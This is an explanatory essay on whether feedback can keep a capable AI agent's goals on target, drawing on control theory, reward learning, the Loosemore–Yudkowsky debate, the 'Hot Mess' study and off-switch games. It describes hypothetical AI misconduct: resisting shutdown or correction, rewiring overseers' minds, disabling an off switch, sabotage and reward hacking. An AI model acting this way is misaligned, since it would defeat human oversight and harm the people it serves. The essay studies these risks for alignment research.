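# Can feedback from the world keep a capable agent's goals tied to intended outcomes?

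## What would it mean for feedback to keep an agent's goals on target?

In a feedback loop, a system measures a result, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Engineers build these loops into thermostats and autopilots, and animals use them to regulate body temperature and blood sugar. AI training is a related process in which developers score what a model does and adjust the model so that it scores better. Because feedback corrects so many kinds of error, some people expect it to correct the goals of very capable AI systems too, perhaps even a superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. Others think feedback makes a system better at understanding the world and acting in it, but can still leave it with goals that nobody intended.

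The intended outcome is the state of the world that the people who build or use a system want it to bring about. An agent's goal is whatever it acts to bring about, whether or not anyone intended it. For feedback to keep goals on target, some process has to detect a gap between the two and close it.

### A thermostat beside a lamp

A household thermostat has a target (a setting of 70°F, say), a sensor, a comparison between the two, and an action, which is to run the furnace. In the vocabulary of Oxford University Press' *Box Extension 10.3*, a textbook supplement, the air temperature is the "controlled variable" and the furnace an "effector". Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, apply control theory to AI agents and give the general form:

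u(t) = K(r(t) − y(t))

Here r is the target, y the measured result, K the strength of the reaction and u the corrective action.

Such a loop can reduce an error without information about its cause. Stanford's *Feedback control systems* gives the example of a heater with a target of 150°F. If the surroundings are 5°F colder than the designer assumed, a heater running at fixed power ends up 5°F too cold. Feedback divides that error by 1 + αk, where α is the warming per watt and k is the extra watts the controller supplies per degree of shortfall. With α = 1 and k = 10, the error falls to 0.45°F. The error from an unexpected source of heat shrinks in the same proportion, and a larger k reduces both errors further.

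Now put a lamp next to the sensor of a room thermostat, so that the sensor reads b degrees warmer than the room. Adding b to the measured temperature in the same equations, and leaving everything else as the designer assumed, gives:

room error = −b × αk / (1 + αk)

If the lamp adds 10°F, the room settles 9.1°F below the setting when αk is 10, and 9.9°F below when αk is 100. Strengthening the loop shrank every other error, but it pushes this one towards the full 10°F. The room stays cold even though the sensor correctly measures the air around it, the comparison is right, and the furnace responds.

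A cleverer controller that learns from its own records might correct its beliefs, for example about how fast the house loses heat on windy nights, or its methods, for example by starting the furnace half an hour earlier. It might also correctly learn that the reading climbs whenever the lamp is on. If its target is a reading of 70, it can use the lamp to warm the sensor and burn less fuel. If its target is a warm room, it should discount the reading. The controller can't learn from further readings which of these targets it ought to have.

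The formula shows why, because the loop calculates with r but never adjusts it. Argyris (1977) called this single-loop learning in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*. A thermostat set to 68 degrees tries to hold the room at that temperature, but it can't check whether 68 is the right setting. Changing the target takes another loop with its own standard, usually a person who feels cold and moves the lamp.

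Machines can have outer loops too. Wang and colleagues borrow a two-level design from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A fast inner loop keeps the system within acceptable bounds, and a slow outer loop revises those bounds when the system keeps breaching them. This changes the inner loop's target, but the outer loop needs a standard for judging which bounds are better, and it does not revise that standard. However many loops an engineer adds, the top loop's target comes from outside them. In the lamp case, the outer loop would never start, because the reading stays within bounds.

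### Perceptual control theory

William T. Powers, a control engineer, based a theory of psychology on the difference between a sensor's reading and the actual state of the world. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), he argued that organisms act to keep their sensory input matched to internal reference values, a view now known as perceptual control theory. In the strict sense Powers gives in *Perceptual Control Theory at 40* (1994), a system controls a variable if it holds that variable in some arbitrary state against other unpredictable influences of comparable size. For example, crosswinds, a tilted road and a soft tyre all push a car sideways, and the driver's steering cancels them. The driver doesn't need to sense any of these forces, only to see where the car is relative to the road ahead and steer to match that view to the intended one.

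*Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) proposes relabelling the "output" arrow in the standard control-loop diagram "irrelevant side effects". Effects that never return to the system's input matter only to an observer or a user. People can therefore rely on a control system only if its input depends strictly on the effect they want and they protect that input from all other influences. An agent that tampered with its own sensors would deliberately break this rule, which the lamp breaks by accident.

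An outcome that a system doesn't perceive can still go well for years. With no lamp nearby, the room is warm whenever the thermostat's sensor is, and nobody has reason to ask which of the two temperatures the thermostat controls. Richard Marken, in his foreword to Powers's *Living Control Systems* (1989), points out that a living control system produces many results and controls only some of them. Powers proposed finding out which by disturbing a variable and seeing whether the system acts to cancel the disturbance. To tell the room's temperature from the sensor's, the disturbance has to affect the two differently. If the lamp stays on and someone opens a window, the furnace brings the room back to its earlier temperature, as if room temperature were the controlled variable. If someone switches the lamp on or off instead, the room's temperature shifts while the sensor's reading holds steady,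 which shows that the thermostat controls the reading.

Powers also considered how to correct someone else's target. In a tracking experiment, a person is supposed to hold a cursor on a mark, but could just as easily hold it a fixed distance to one side. The experimenter would then see an error where the subject sees none. The only remedy is to stop and persuade the subject to adopt a different target, whereas the user of a thermostat can change its target by turning the dial. A trained AI system falls between these cases, because its developers can alter it from outside but have no dial that sets its goal.

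Perceptual control theory remains a minority view in psychology; Powers complained in 1989 of having written the same introductory article for nearly 30 years. Its claim that all behaviour is the control of perception is open to doubt, because someone who buys life insurance acts for the sake of an outcome they will never perceive. A defender can answer that the buyer is controlling a present perception, a sense that the family is provided for, but that sort of answer makes the theory hard to refute. The narrower engineering point, that feedback can correct an agent only through what it perceives, holds either way, even when the agent's goal concerns something it will never perceive. The buyer won't learn that the insurer is insolvent, for example, unless some signal reveals it.

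### Changing the system, or serving it

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) described machines that learned to play checkers. During a game, such a machine scores each possible move by weighting factors such as pieces won and mobility, then plays the highest-scoring move. From time to time it stops playing and uses the record of past games to work out which weights would best have separated wins from losses. It then plays on with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the machines could beat the people who had programmed them.

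The opponent's moves are feedback during action, which the machine uses to pursue its goals without being changed by it. The review of past games is feedback during training, and it changes the machine, including which positions it tries to reach. Current AI agents get feedback in the same two ways. Wang and colleagues describe agents in which a language model calls a tool, reads the result (such as a compiler's error message) and acts again. The result is added to the text the model is working from, but the model itself stays fixed. An agent will use the error message to fix a bug whether it is writing the program its user wants or a program to rob its user.

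Feedback during action can shift an agent's effective goal. Wang and colleagues warn of "goal drift" in long tasks, where intermediate results crowd out the original instruction and move the agent away from the intended outcome. One of their remedies is to insert the instruction again. For feedback to correct an agent's goals, it would have to work through training, or the agent would have to choose to revise its own goals in light of what it learns.

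Training runs on numbers. A reward is a number that a learning system receives after it acts, and that training pushes it to increase. A loss function is the measure of error that training reduces. Either can draw on signals from the environment or on signals from people. Chess is the easy case for the environment: Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, assigns 1 to a winning position, −1 to a losing one and 0 to everything else. Where nobody can write down such a rule, developers can show people two stretches of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function to the answers. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that the function gives to the two stretches, the usual model is:

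probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If the reward function scores A 2 points higher than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so it is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if the person picks B. Training adjusts the reward function to reduce the total loss.

Feedback from the environment and feedback from people's choices have different weaknesses. Whether an agent lost a game doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the environment carries no information about what people intended, and someone still had to decide to count winning as success. People's choices do carry information about what they intended, but only for the things they saw and understood.

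The reward from either source is normally a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended outcome. Van Roy gives an example in which a small error in the proxy leads an agent to the worst possible behavior. The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. It can pass through an unpleasant intermediate state, with a reward of −1 per step, to reach a goal with a reward of M, after which it returns to the ordinary state for a long wait. If M is 1,000 and the wait is about 100 steps, repeating this cycle earns roughly 10 per step. Suppose the designer, knowing that the intermediate state leads to the goal, credits it with a twentieth of M, or 50. The best policy under the proxy is then to enter the intermediate state and stay there, earning a proxy reward of 50 per step. The true return of that policy is −1 per step, the lowest available.

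Van Roy cites a similar result from an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but an agent trained on people's choices climbed to the top of the ladder and stalled there. The theorem behind the three-state example applies only when the payoffs are large enough and the waits are long enough. It shows that a slight error in a proxy can be ruinous, but not how often slight errors are.

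Two more terms concern what happens after training. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. For example, an installer who checks the thermostat with the lamp off will miss the fault that appears when the lamp is on. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept and assist correction, including changes to its goals and shutdown. The subject in Powers's experiment who will not move the cursor back to the mark lacks this disposition.

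### Wiener's warning

Moving the lamp works because a cold room does harm slowly enough for someone to fix the problem. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in the same 1960 article that people might not have time to step in. He wrote that human action itself depends on feedback, so the power to stop a machine is useless without timely information about when to stop it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body. Wiener also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. His argument applies to any machine that acts faster than its owner can respond, even if it is no cleverer than the owner.

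Norbert Wiener advised that when a machine's action is too fast and irrevocable for people to interfere, they should be quite sure that the purpose put into it is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's advice matters when a machine might have the wrong purpose and acts too fast for people to correct it. If the machine is slow, people can see the trouble and fix it before it does much harm. Owners of a fast machine can also limit the harm by keeping their ability to intervene. An owner who counts the stock every Friday and stops the line when the warehouse is full loses about a week's bottles, but gives up some of the speed that made the machine worth buying. Wiener doubted that people could keep both control and ability forever. He observed that a slaveholder wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and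 complete subservience are incompatible. He applied this to machines by analogy and gave no separate argument that greater ability must make them less corrigible.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Feedback will keep a capable agent's goals on target" can be read as a guarantee that any agent with enough capability and feedback will end up pursuing the intended outcome. A single sound counterexample would refute this. The thermostat is not a counterexample, because defenders of the guarantee have in mind agents that can find out about the lamp and understand why it matters.

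A more modest version of the claim is that feedback makes intended goals likely, at least under the training and supervision that developers actually use. A single failure or success can't settle whether this is true. Testing it requires measuring how often systems go wrong, and whether that rate rises as they become more capable and meet new situations.

A weaker claim is that feedback helps, meaning that goals end up closer to the intended ones with it than without it. This could be true even if most systems ended up with the wrong goals, so it offers little reassurance about a system whose first serious mistake people could not undo. Feedback also does not always help. In the equations for the lamp, setting k to zero removes the feedback, and the room sits at exactly 70°F.

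## Would an agent that knows it can be wrong correct its own goals?

Unlike a thermostat, a superintelligence could find out that the people in the room are cold, because they would tell it. It would also know that its own reasoning sometimes goes wrong. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, argued that an agent that knew both things would end up correcting itself.

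Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, was attacking a kind of story that had become popular among people worried about AI. Programmers tell a superintelligence to make humans happy, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure, while they protest. In a version by Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, the system rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore replied that most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine superintelligent for proposing it. His argument has four steps:

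1. A superintelligence knows that its reasoning is fallible.
2. When its makers object to a plan, their objections are evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.
3. An agent that knows it is fallible, has strong evidence of an error and carries on regardless is incoherent, and no superintelligence could tolerate that incoherence.
4. So a superintelligence would check its plans with its makers, and revise whatever part of its design produced the bad ones.

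Step 1 is hard to dispute. Loosemore points out that abstract terms have imprecise boundaries, that new information overturns old beliefs, and that probability estimates contain errors. Any real system also has to cut its searches short, so its conclusions can depend on where a search happened to stop. A system able to outwit humanity would know that its own reasoning has these limits.

It would go ahead with the drip anyway only if it treated its own conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A system that follows the doctrine can still hold uncertain beliefs, such as that a plan has a 90% chance of working, but it can't take evidence as a sign that the reasoning behind the 90% was wrong.

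Loosemore thinks people assume the doctrine because they have one design in mind, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. Such a system stores its knowledge as explicit statements with degrees of truth, writes its goal in the same form, and picks the actions with the highest expected utility. One badly worded goal can then make the whole system act wrongly. He contrasts this design with "swarm relaxation" systems, in which many small elements keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. The goal is spread across the whole system, so a plan to drug unwilling people would conflict with much of what the system had learned about people. He noted that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind, while the world's roughly seven billion humans were all of the swarm kind.

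He also predicted that even a badly designed logical AI would notice that the doctrine conflicted with its own fallibility, and would rebuild itself as a swarm system. If he is right, feedback would correct any sufficiently capable agent, whatever goal its makers had given it.

Loosemore's contrast between the two designs doesn't establish whether an agent would correct its own goals. Today's AI models are neural networks, which are closer to his swarm than to his logical machine, yet developers still train them to raise a single number. Weak constraints also conflict, and the result then depends on their weights. A swarm design doesn't determine those weights, such as how much people's consent should count against their happiness.

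### Smiling faces

Loosemore joined an argument that Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had been having for years. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then using what they learned to define what more powerful machines value. Yudkowsky objected in May 2003 that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine. By 2006 the example had changed to molecular smiley faces, which the machine would spread across the galaxy.

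In an email of 5 June 2006, Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would read expressions better than people do and would certainly not be fooled by a smiley face. On 7 June he demanded to know whether Yudkowsky was predicting a failure of intelligence or of friendliness. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. Loosemore later quoted this with approval.

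Yudkowsky chose friendliness. In his reply of 12 June, he granted that a superintelligence could tell the two kinds of face apart. Even a trivial program can do that, since any two different images are different strings of ones and zeros. The outcome depends on which images the machine puts in the category it values, and images don't come with labels. He illustrated this with a story, possibly untrue, about an army neural network that learned to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks. It did so by detecting the weather, because the researchers had taken the tank photographs on cloudy days and the others on sunny days. They could have used the same photographs and labels to train a weather detector, so a network the size of a planet would have gone wrong in the same way if given the same examples.

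Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, counts the ways to sort images into smiles and non-smiles. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 such images, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to that number. In a smaller example, images two pixels on a side have four pixels, which makes 16 possible images and 2^16, or 65,536, ways to sort them. If a trainer labels 10 of the 16, there are still 2^6, or 64, ways to sort them that agree with every label. Any given unlabelled image counts as a smile in half of those 64. More computing power doesn't narrow the choice, because all 64 fit the labels perfectly. Which one the learner picks depends on its built-in preference for some categories over others, and that preference may not match the trainer's.

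Hibbard had a good answer to this. In 2004 he had replaced the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning and gets its reward from people's agreement. On 15 June he argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind with that reward would learn what people agree on, and people clearly agree that a smiley face isn't a human. People learn to understand one another in much the same way. Current language models partly support his argument, since they usually sort unfamiliar cases as a person would. Learning human categories may be less of an obstacle than the enormous numbers suggest.

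Yudkowsky thought the new design only moved the problem. The machine would now value signs of agreement, and tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" could supply far more of those than people could. He also doubted that correction would arrive in time. A young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, he wrote on 6 June, so nobody teaches it that they are a mistake. Once it can make them, it can make so many that people's frowns count for little. That last step assumes that the machine adds smiles and frowns into one total. No number of smiley faces could outweigh a human veto, but the designers would have to build one in.

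### "The genie knows, but doesn't care"

Hibbard's and Loosemore's arguments both require the system's knowledge of what people want to govern what it pursues. The main reply is that a system can have this knowledge without acting on it, which Rob Bensinger summarized in 2013 as "the genie knows, but doesn't care." In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum discussion of Loosemore's paper, one commenter answers no, saying that Yudkowsky does not expect the AI to think itself infallible. On this account, the AI would understand the protests and conclude that its programmers regard its goal as a mistake, but it would carry on because they had built it to make people happy rather than to do what they wanted.

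The mathematics of expected utility shows how this can happen. Let U(s) be the value an agent assigns to an outcome s. After an observation o, the agent chooses the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a | o) = Σ P(s | a, o) × U(s)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes. The observation changes the probabilities, P, but it does not appear in U.

Suppose an outcome has two features: h, which is people's happiness on a scale from 0 to 100, and w, which is whether the makers approve. The Nanny's utility is h. At first it thinks the drip has a 90% chance of producing a happiness of 100 and a 10% chance of producing 0, for an expected utility of 90. Ordinary help, such as better medicine, would produce 60 for certain. The Nanny also thinks there is a 50% chance that its makers would approve of the drip.

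Then the makers object. The Nanny lowers its estimate of their approval from 50% to 1%, which is the sort of learning Loosemore expected, but this has no direct effect on the decision because U doesn't depend on w. The Nanny also sees that the makers may interfere, so it lowers the drip's chance of success to 70%. The drip now scores 70, which is still higher than 60. If the makers could push the chance of success below 60%, the Nanny would drop the plan, at least until it found a way around them.

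The Nanny wouldn't rewrite its goal either. Suppose it considers switching to a utility that counts only happiness its makers approve of. It has to judge the switch by its current utility. With the new goal it would choose ordinary help, which is worth 60 by that measure, while with the old goal it expects 70. The Nanny doesn't have to think itself infallible to reason this way. It allows a 30% chance that the drip will fail, and it could doubt its own arithmetic too. A commenter in the forum discussion suggests calling the property "value infallibility" instead.

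The same objection has a large effect under a different U. If outcomes without the makers' approval are worth nothing, and approval is independent of success, the drip's score falls from 45 to 0.7 when they object. But the agent can then raise its score by changing the makers' minds, and Yudkowsky had warned that rewiring the programmers' brains might do this better than any change to the code. Loosemore found this absurd, and asked why a system that must check with its programmers before it acts would rewire their brains before checking. His argument works if checking is a rule that covers every action, including rewiring, but not if approval is just another quantity for the agent to increase. Designers could also make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that objections change what it tries to achieve, but they would have to build that in too.

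Loosemore was not persuaded. In the forum discussion, he says the doctrine was only ever a label for this behaviour, in which a system sticks to the literal reading of its goal despite massive evidence that the reading is wrong. He gives the example of a gardening AI whose goal is to pick strawberries and whose planner chooses a flamethrower. The AI knows that the fruit will reach the kitchen as charcoal, that the cooks are protesting, and that bad programming is the cause. Loosemore argues that if it goes ahead, it is acting as though its planner were always right.

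However, the example supports his critics. If the gardener's goal is to deliver strawberries, producing charcoal fails to achieve it, so a system that maximises expected utility would put the flamethrower down whether or not anyone protested. The drip, by contrast, satisfies the Nanny's goal.

The dispute therefore depends on what "gone wrong" means in step 2 of Loosemore's argument. It could mean that the agent is departing from what its makers intended. Their objections may show this, and it is true of the Nanny, but an agent can coherently depart from an intention that isn't part of its goal, so step 3 fails. It could instead mean that the agent is failing at its own goal. Carrying on would then be incoherent, but the makers' objections show such a failure only if the goal already refers to their wishes or if they have spotted a practical flaw in the plan.

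Loosemore's challenge to the idea of a fixed goal is stronger. People generally accept that an agent will revise its instrumental goals, the ones it pursues as means to something else, when they clash with what it learns. He sees no good reason to exempt terminal goals, which it pursues for their own sake, and would have many contextual constraints keep every goal in check. A critic answers that whatever process the agent uses to change its goals is then its real fixed value, much as the top loop of a control system keeps its own target. Another commenter says this stretches the word "goal", since a program that crashes didn't have the goal of crashing. That seems right, and an agent might well have no fixed goal to protect. But its goals wouldn't necessarily drift towards what its makers intended.

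Loosemore's argument fails as a guarantee because the Nanny is coherent, but it could still be right about the systems people will build. He admits that with certain planning mechanisms "you absolutely would get the crazy (to us) behaviors" his opponents describe. He isn't worried, because he thinks such a system would behave so erratically throughout its development that it would never learn enough to outsmart humanity.

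### Would the mistakes show in time?

That prediction suggests the weaker claim that people will do the correcting. A fallible system will make mistakes while it is still weak, and its makers will see them and fix the system. An early system with the wrong goal should also be bad at hiding that goal.

In an online debate in January 2025, one participant argued that AIs should be expected to make many mistakes. Knowing facts about a task is different from knowing how to do it, and people mostly learn how by trying and failing. An AI attempting something radically new would have no earlier attempts to study, so it would have to fail too. Companies will also release their systems long before they are close to omnipotent, so the public will see them get a lot wrong, and there would be no long, quiet period in which an AI only gathered strength.

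The person who made this argument did not find it reassuring. He expected that people would not be able to recognise a superintelligence's errors, and that it might accidentally kill everyone while trying out very advanced physics. At most, he hoped that a system aware of how badly it could fail might become reluctant to act.

Critics doubted that a capable system's mistakes would do much to protect people. One observed that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong, but that errors like that don't help chimpanzees in a conflict with humans. People learn from others' failures through schools and books, and a system that had absorbed all of that knowledge and could run good simulations might need few failures of its own. It might also need only one success, so if it could launch a hundred different attempts at once, 99 of them could fail.

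Another objection is that repairs guided by feedback leave behind the faults nobody notices. Suppose a system has 100 faults, of which 95 cause trouble that people notice and 5 do not. After some years of repairs, only the 5 are left. The system looks close to perfect, and its makers relax more each year that passes without an accident. Feedback has made the system far more useful but has given them no information about the remaining faults.

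Wrong goals could easily be among those faults. They can be harder to notice than errors of method, which usually make the task fail, because an agent with a wrong goal can appear to succeed. Yudkowsky describes Hibbard's machine as working well early on because, at that stage, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers.

Even so, a weak agent that wanted smiles might sometimes pursue them clumsily, for example by holding a photo of a smile up to its own camera. If its developers repeatedly caught it doing this, they would learn that its goal was wrong while it was still easy to fix. They would learn much less from unrelated mistakes. How much early failures reveal about goals therefore depends partly on whether AI models fail in consistent ways.

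### Random and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure this, in research for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. An archer whose arrows all land a foot to the left of the target has a systematic error, or bias. One whose arrows scatter evenly around the target has a random error, or variance. The two add up to the total:

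error = bias² + variance

The study's main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by error. It is 0 when the model makes the same mistake every time, as an agent steadily pursuing the wrong goal might, and 1 when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models (o3-mini and o4-mini) and the Qwen3 family, and generally ran each model at least 30 times on each question. The tests included graduate-level science questions, a general knowledge benchmark, 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objective.

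The programming tasks are the simplest to work through. Each comes with automatic tests that the model's code should pass. If the code passes a given test in a fraction p of the runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). A model that fails the test in all 30 runs has an incoherence of 0. If it fails in 3 of the 30, the error is 0.1, with 0.01 from bias and 0.09 from variance, and the incoherence is 0.9.

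For every model and every kind of task, errors became more incoherent as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests an explanation based on the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can lead to more of the possible answers than a short one can. The correlation holds even if this explanation is right, but its cause is uncertain.

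Size had a less consistent effect. On the general knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones when the questions were easy, and less coherent errors on the hardest group, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that their aim at the lowest point improved faster than their reliability in reaching it.

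Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their online summary gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, the Maverick Nanny is a poor guide to what will go wrong. But makers would also be less likely to discover a wrong goal from its early symptoms, because those symptoms would be mixed in with random errors.

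The evidence for that conclusion is thin. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that the measure gives the share of error that is random and ignores how much error there is. A system with a tiny variance and a far smaller bias counts as highly incoherent even though it nearly always hits its target, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent because its behavior never varies. The programming formula has the same quirk. For a single test that a model passes with probability p, incoherence is p(1 − p) divided by 1 − p, which equals p. A model that improves from passing half the time to passing nine times in ten therefore goes from an incoherence of 0.5 to 0.9. A member of the research team accepted some of the criticism, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and saying that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence.

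RobertM also complains that the study leaves out models that deceive on purpose. This matters because, under the study's formula, an agent that sabotages one run out of 30 and does the rest honestly gets an incoherence of 0.97, the same as an agent that slips once by accident. The research dates from the summer of 2025, so its results are weak evidence of how today's much stronger agents fail.

The researchers also collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias didn't change. With the figures from the programming example, averaging ten attempts would cut the variance from 0.09 to 0.009 and leave the squared bias at 0.01, so the share of error that is systematic would rise from a tenth to just over half. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts this way, because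 it can't undo the first one, but the researchers expect other methods of error correction to reduce incoherence too.

Their tests also had clear right answers, and they believe that the models' training objectives did not differ much from the intended ones. For cases where the objectives do differ, they split bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what its developers intended. Greater capability should shrink the first gap along with the variance. They worry that the second gap would then make up most of the error, as the lamp's error did in the thermostat once a stronger loop had shrunk the others.

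## Does it help to make the agent uncertain about what people want?

The Maverick Nanny could learn that its makers objected and carry on anyway, because nothing it learned could change what it valued. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues propose building an agent whose goal is to satisfy people's preferences, without telling it what those preferences are. The agent has to work them out from what people do, so it would treat an objection as evidence about its goal.

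In the equation for expected utility, this adds a second unknown. Let θ stand for what the person wants. After an observation o, the agent scores an action a as:

EU(a | o) = Σ P(s, θ | a, o) × U(s, θ)

U is still a fixed function, but the observation now changes the agent's beliefs about θ, and therefore what it thinks each outcome is worth. Suppose such a Nanny sees a 95% chance that people would value the drip at 100 and a 5% chance that they would value it at −100. It scores the drip at 90. If their protests reverse those odds, the score falls to −90 and the Nanny puts the drip away.

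### Learning a goal by working with someone

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and infers the reward function for which that behaviour would be the best choice. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out two flaws in using this existing method to give a robot its goal. A robot that adopted its owner's reward function would want coffee for itself in the morning, but it ought to want the owner to have coffee. The method also assumes that people act as if they were alone. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches a watching robot very little, whereas a good teacher would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is.

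Their alternative, which researchers now often call an assistance game, has a human and a robot as players:

1. Chance picks the starting situation and θ. The human sees θ, while the robot knows only how likely each value is.
2. Both players see the situation, and each chooses an action.
3. Both get the same reward, which depends on θ.
4. The robot revises its beliefs about θ in light of what the human did, the situation changes, and they play again from step 2.

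Because the players share a reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without anyone programming them to do either. In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Someone with a θ of 0.52 slightly prefers paperclips, so working alone they would make two paperclips. A robot that assumed the person was choosing as if alone would learn only that θ is above a half. If it had started with every value equally likely, it would estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04 in value, but the robot responds by making 50 of each, worth 50.

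Finding the best strategies for such games takes a lot of computation. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced this computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be perfectly rational.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the same group (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) used this idea to study shutdown. A robot in the game is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human, u. It can act at once and bypass the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, by proposing the action and leaving the human free to switch it off.

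A rational human who knows u allows the action if u is positive and stops it if u is negative. Deferring therefore yields whichever is larger, u or 0, and the three choices are worth:

- acting: E[u]
- switching off: 0
- deferring: E[max(u, 0)]

Since max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, its average is at least the value of either alternative. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, deferring is strictly best.

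Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or 1. Deferring is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7, because the human stops the action in the bad case.

People make mistakes, though. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, some good actions get blocked and some bad ones go ahead, so deferring is worth:

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

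This beats acting as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. The robot should leave its switch alone even if the human is only slightly better than a coin toss. That changes as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good:

| Probability that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the human never errs | Deferring wins if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
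| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A robot that is completely certain about what people want has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that, with an imperfectly rational human, a robot will leave its switch working only if it has some uncertainty. For deferring to be worthwhile, the human's decision also has to depend on u. If lightning were equally likely to hit the switch whether the action was good or bad, waiting for it would never be better than choosing the better of acting and switching off.

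Sometimes a robot shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. They also found that giving a robot more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes it more willing to defer but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

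### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky and others at MIRI object that a robot has less reason to defer the more it learns, as the successive rows of the table show. They call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the agent has learned all it can about people's preferences, it learns nothing new from their objections. A capable agent could also anticipate this and avoid shutdown now, so that it can finish learning and then act on what it has learned. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, and they warned that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

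*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a robot can take a person's objection into account and still not obey it. Suppose the robot is 99% sure of its action and the human errs 5% of the time. Out of 10,000 such proposals, 9,900 are good and 100 are bad. The human blocks 495 of the good ones and 95 of the bad ones. A blocked proposal is therefore still good 84% of the time and worth about 5.2 on average, so a robot that is free to override the human will become less confident after the objection but go ahead anyway.

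Asking people what they want can be only slightly better for an agent than acting at once. In Neth's version of an example from Russell, an assistant is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel, which could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by not asking. Neth adds that an agent can have reason to turn down even free information if it gives extra weight to the worst case or doubts that it will update its beliefs correctly.

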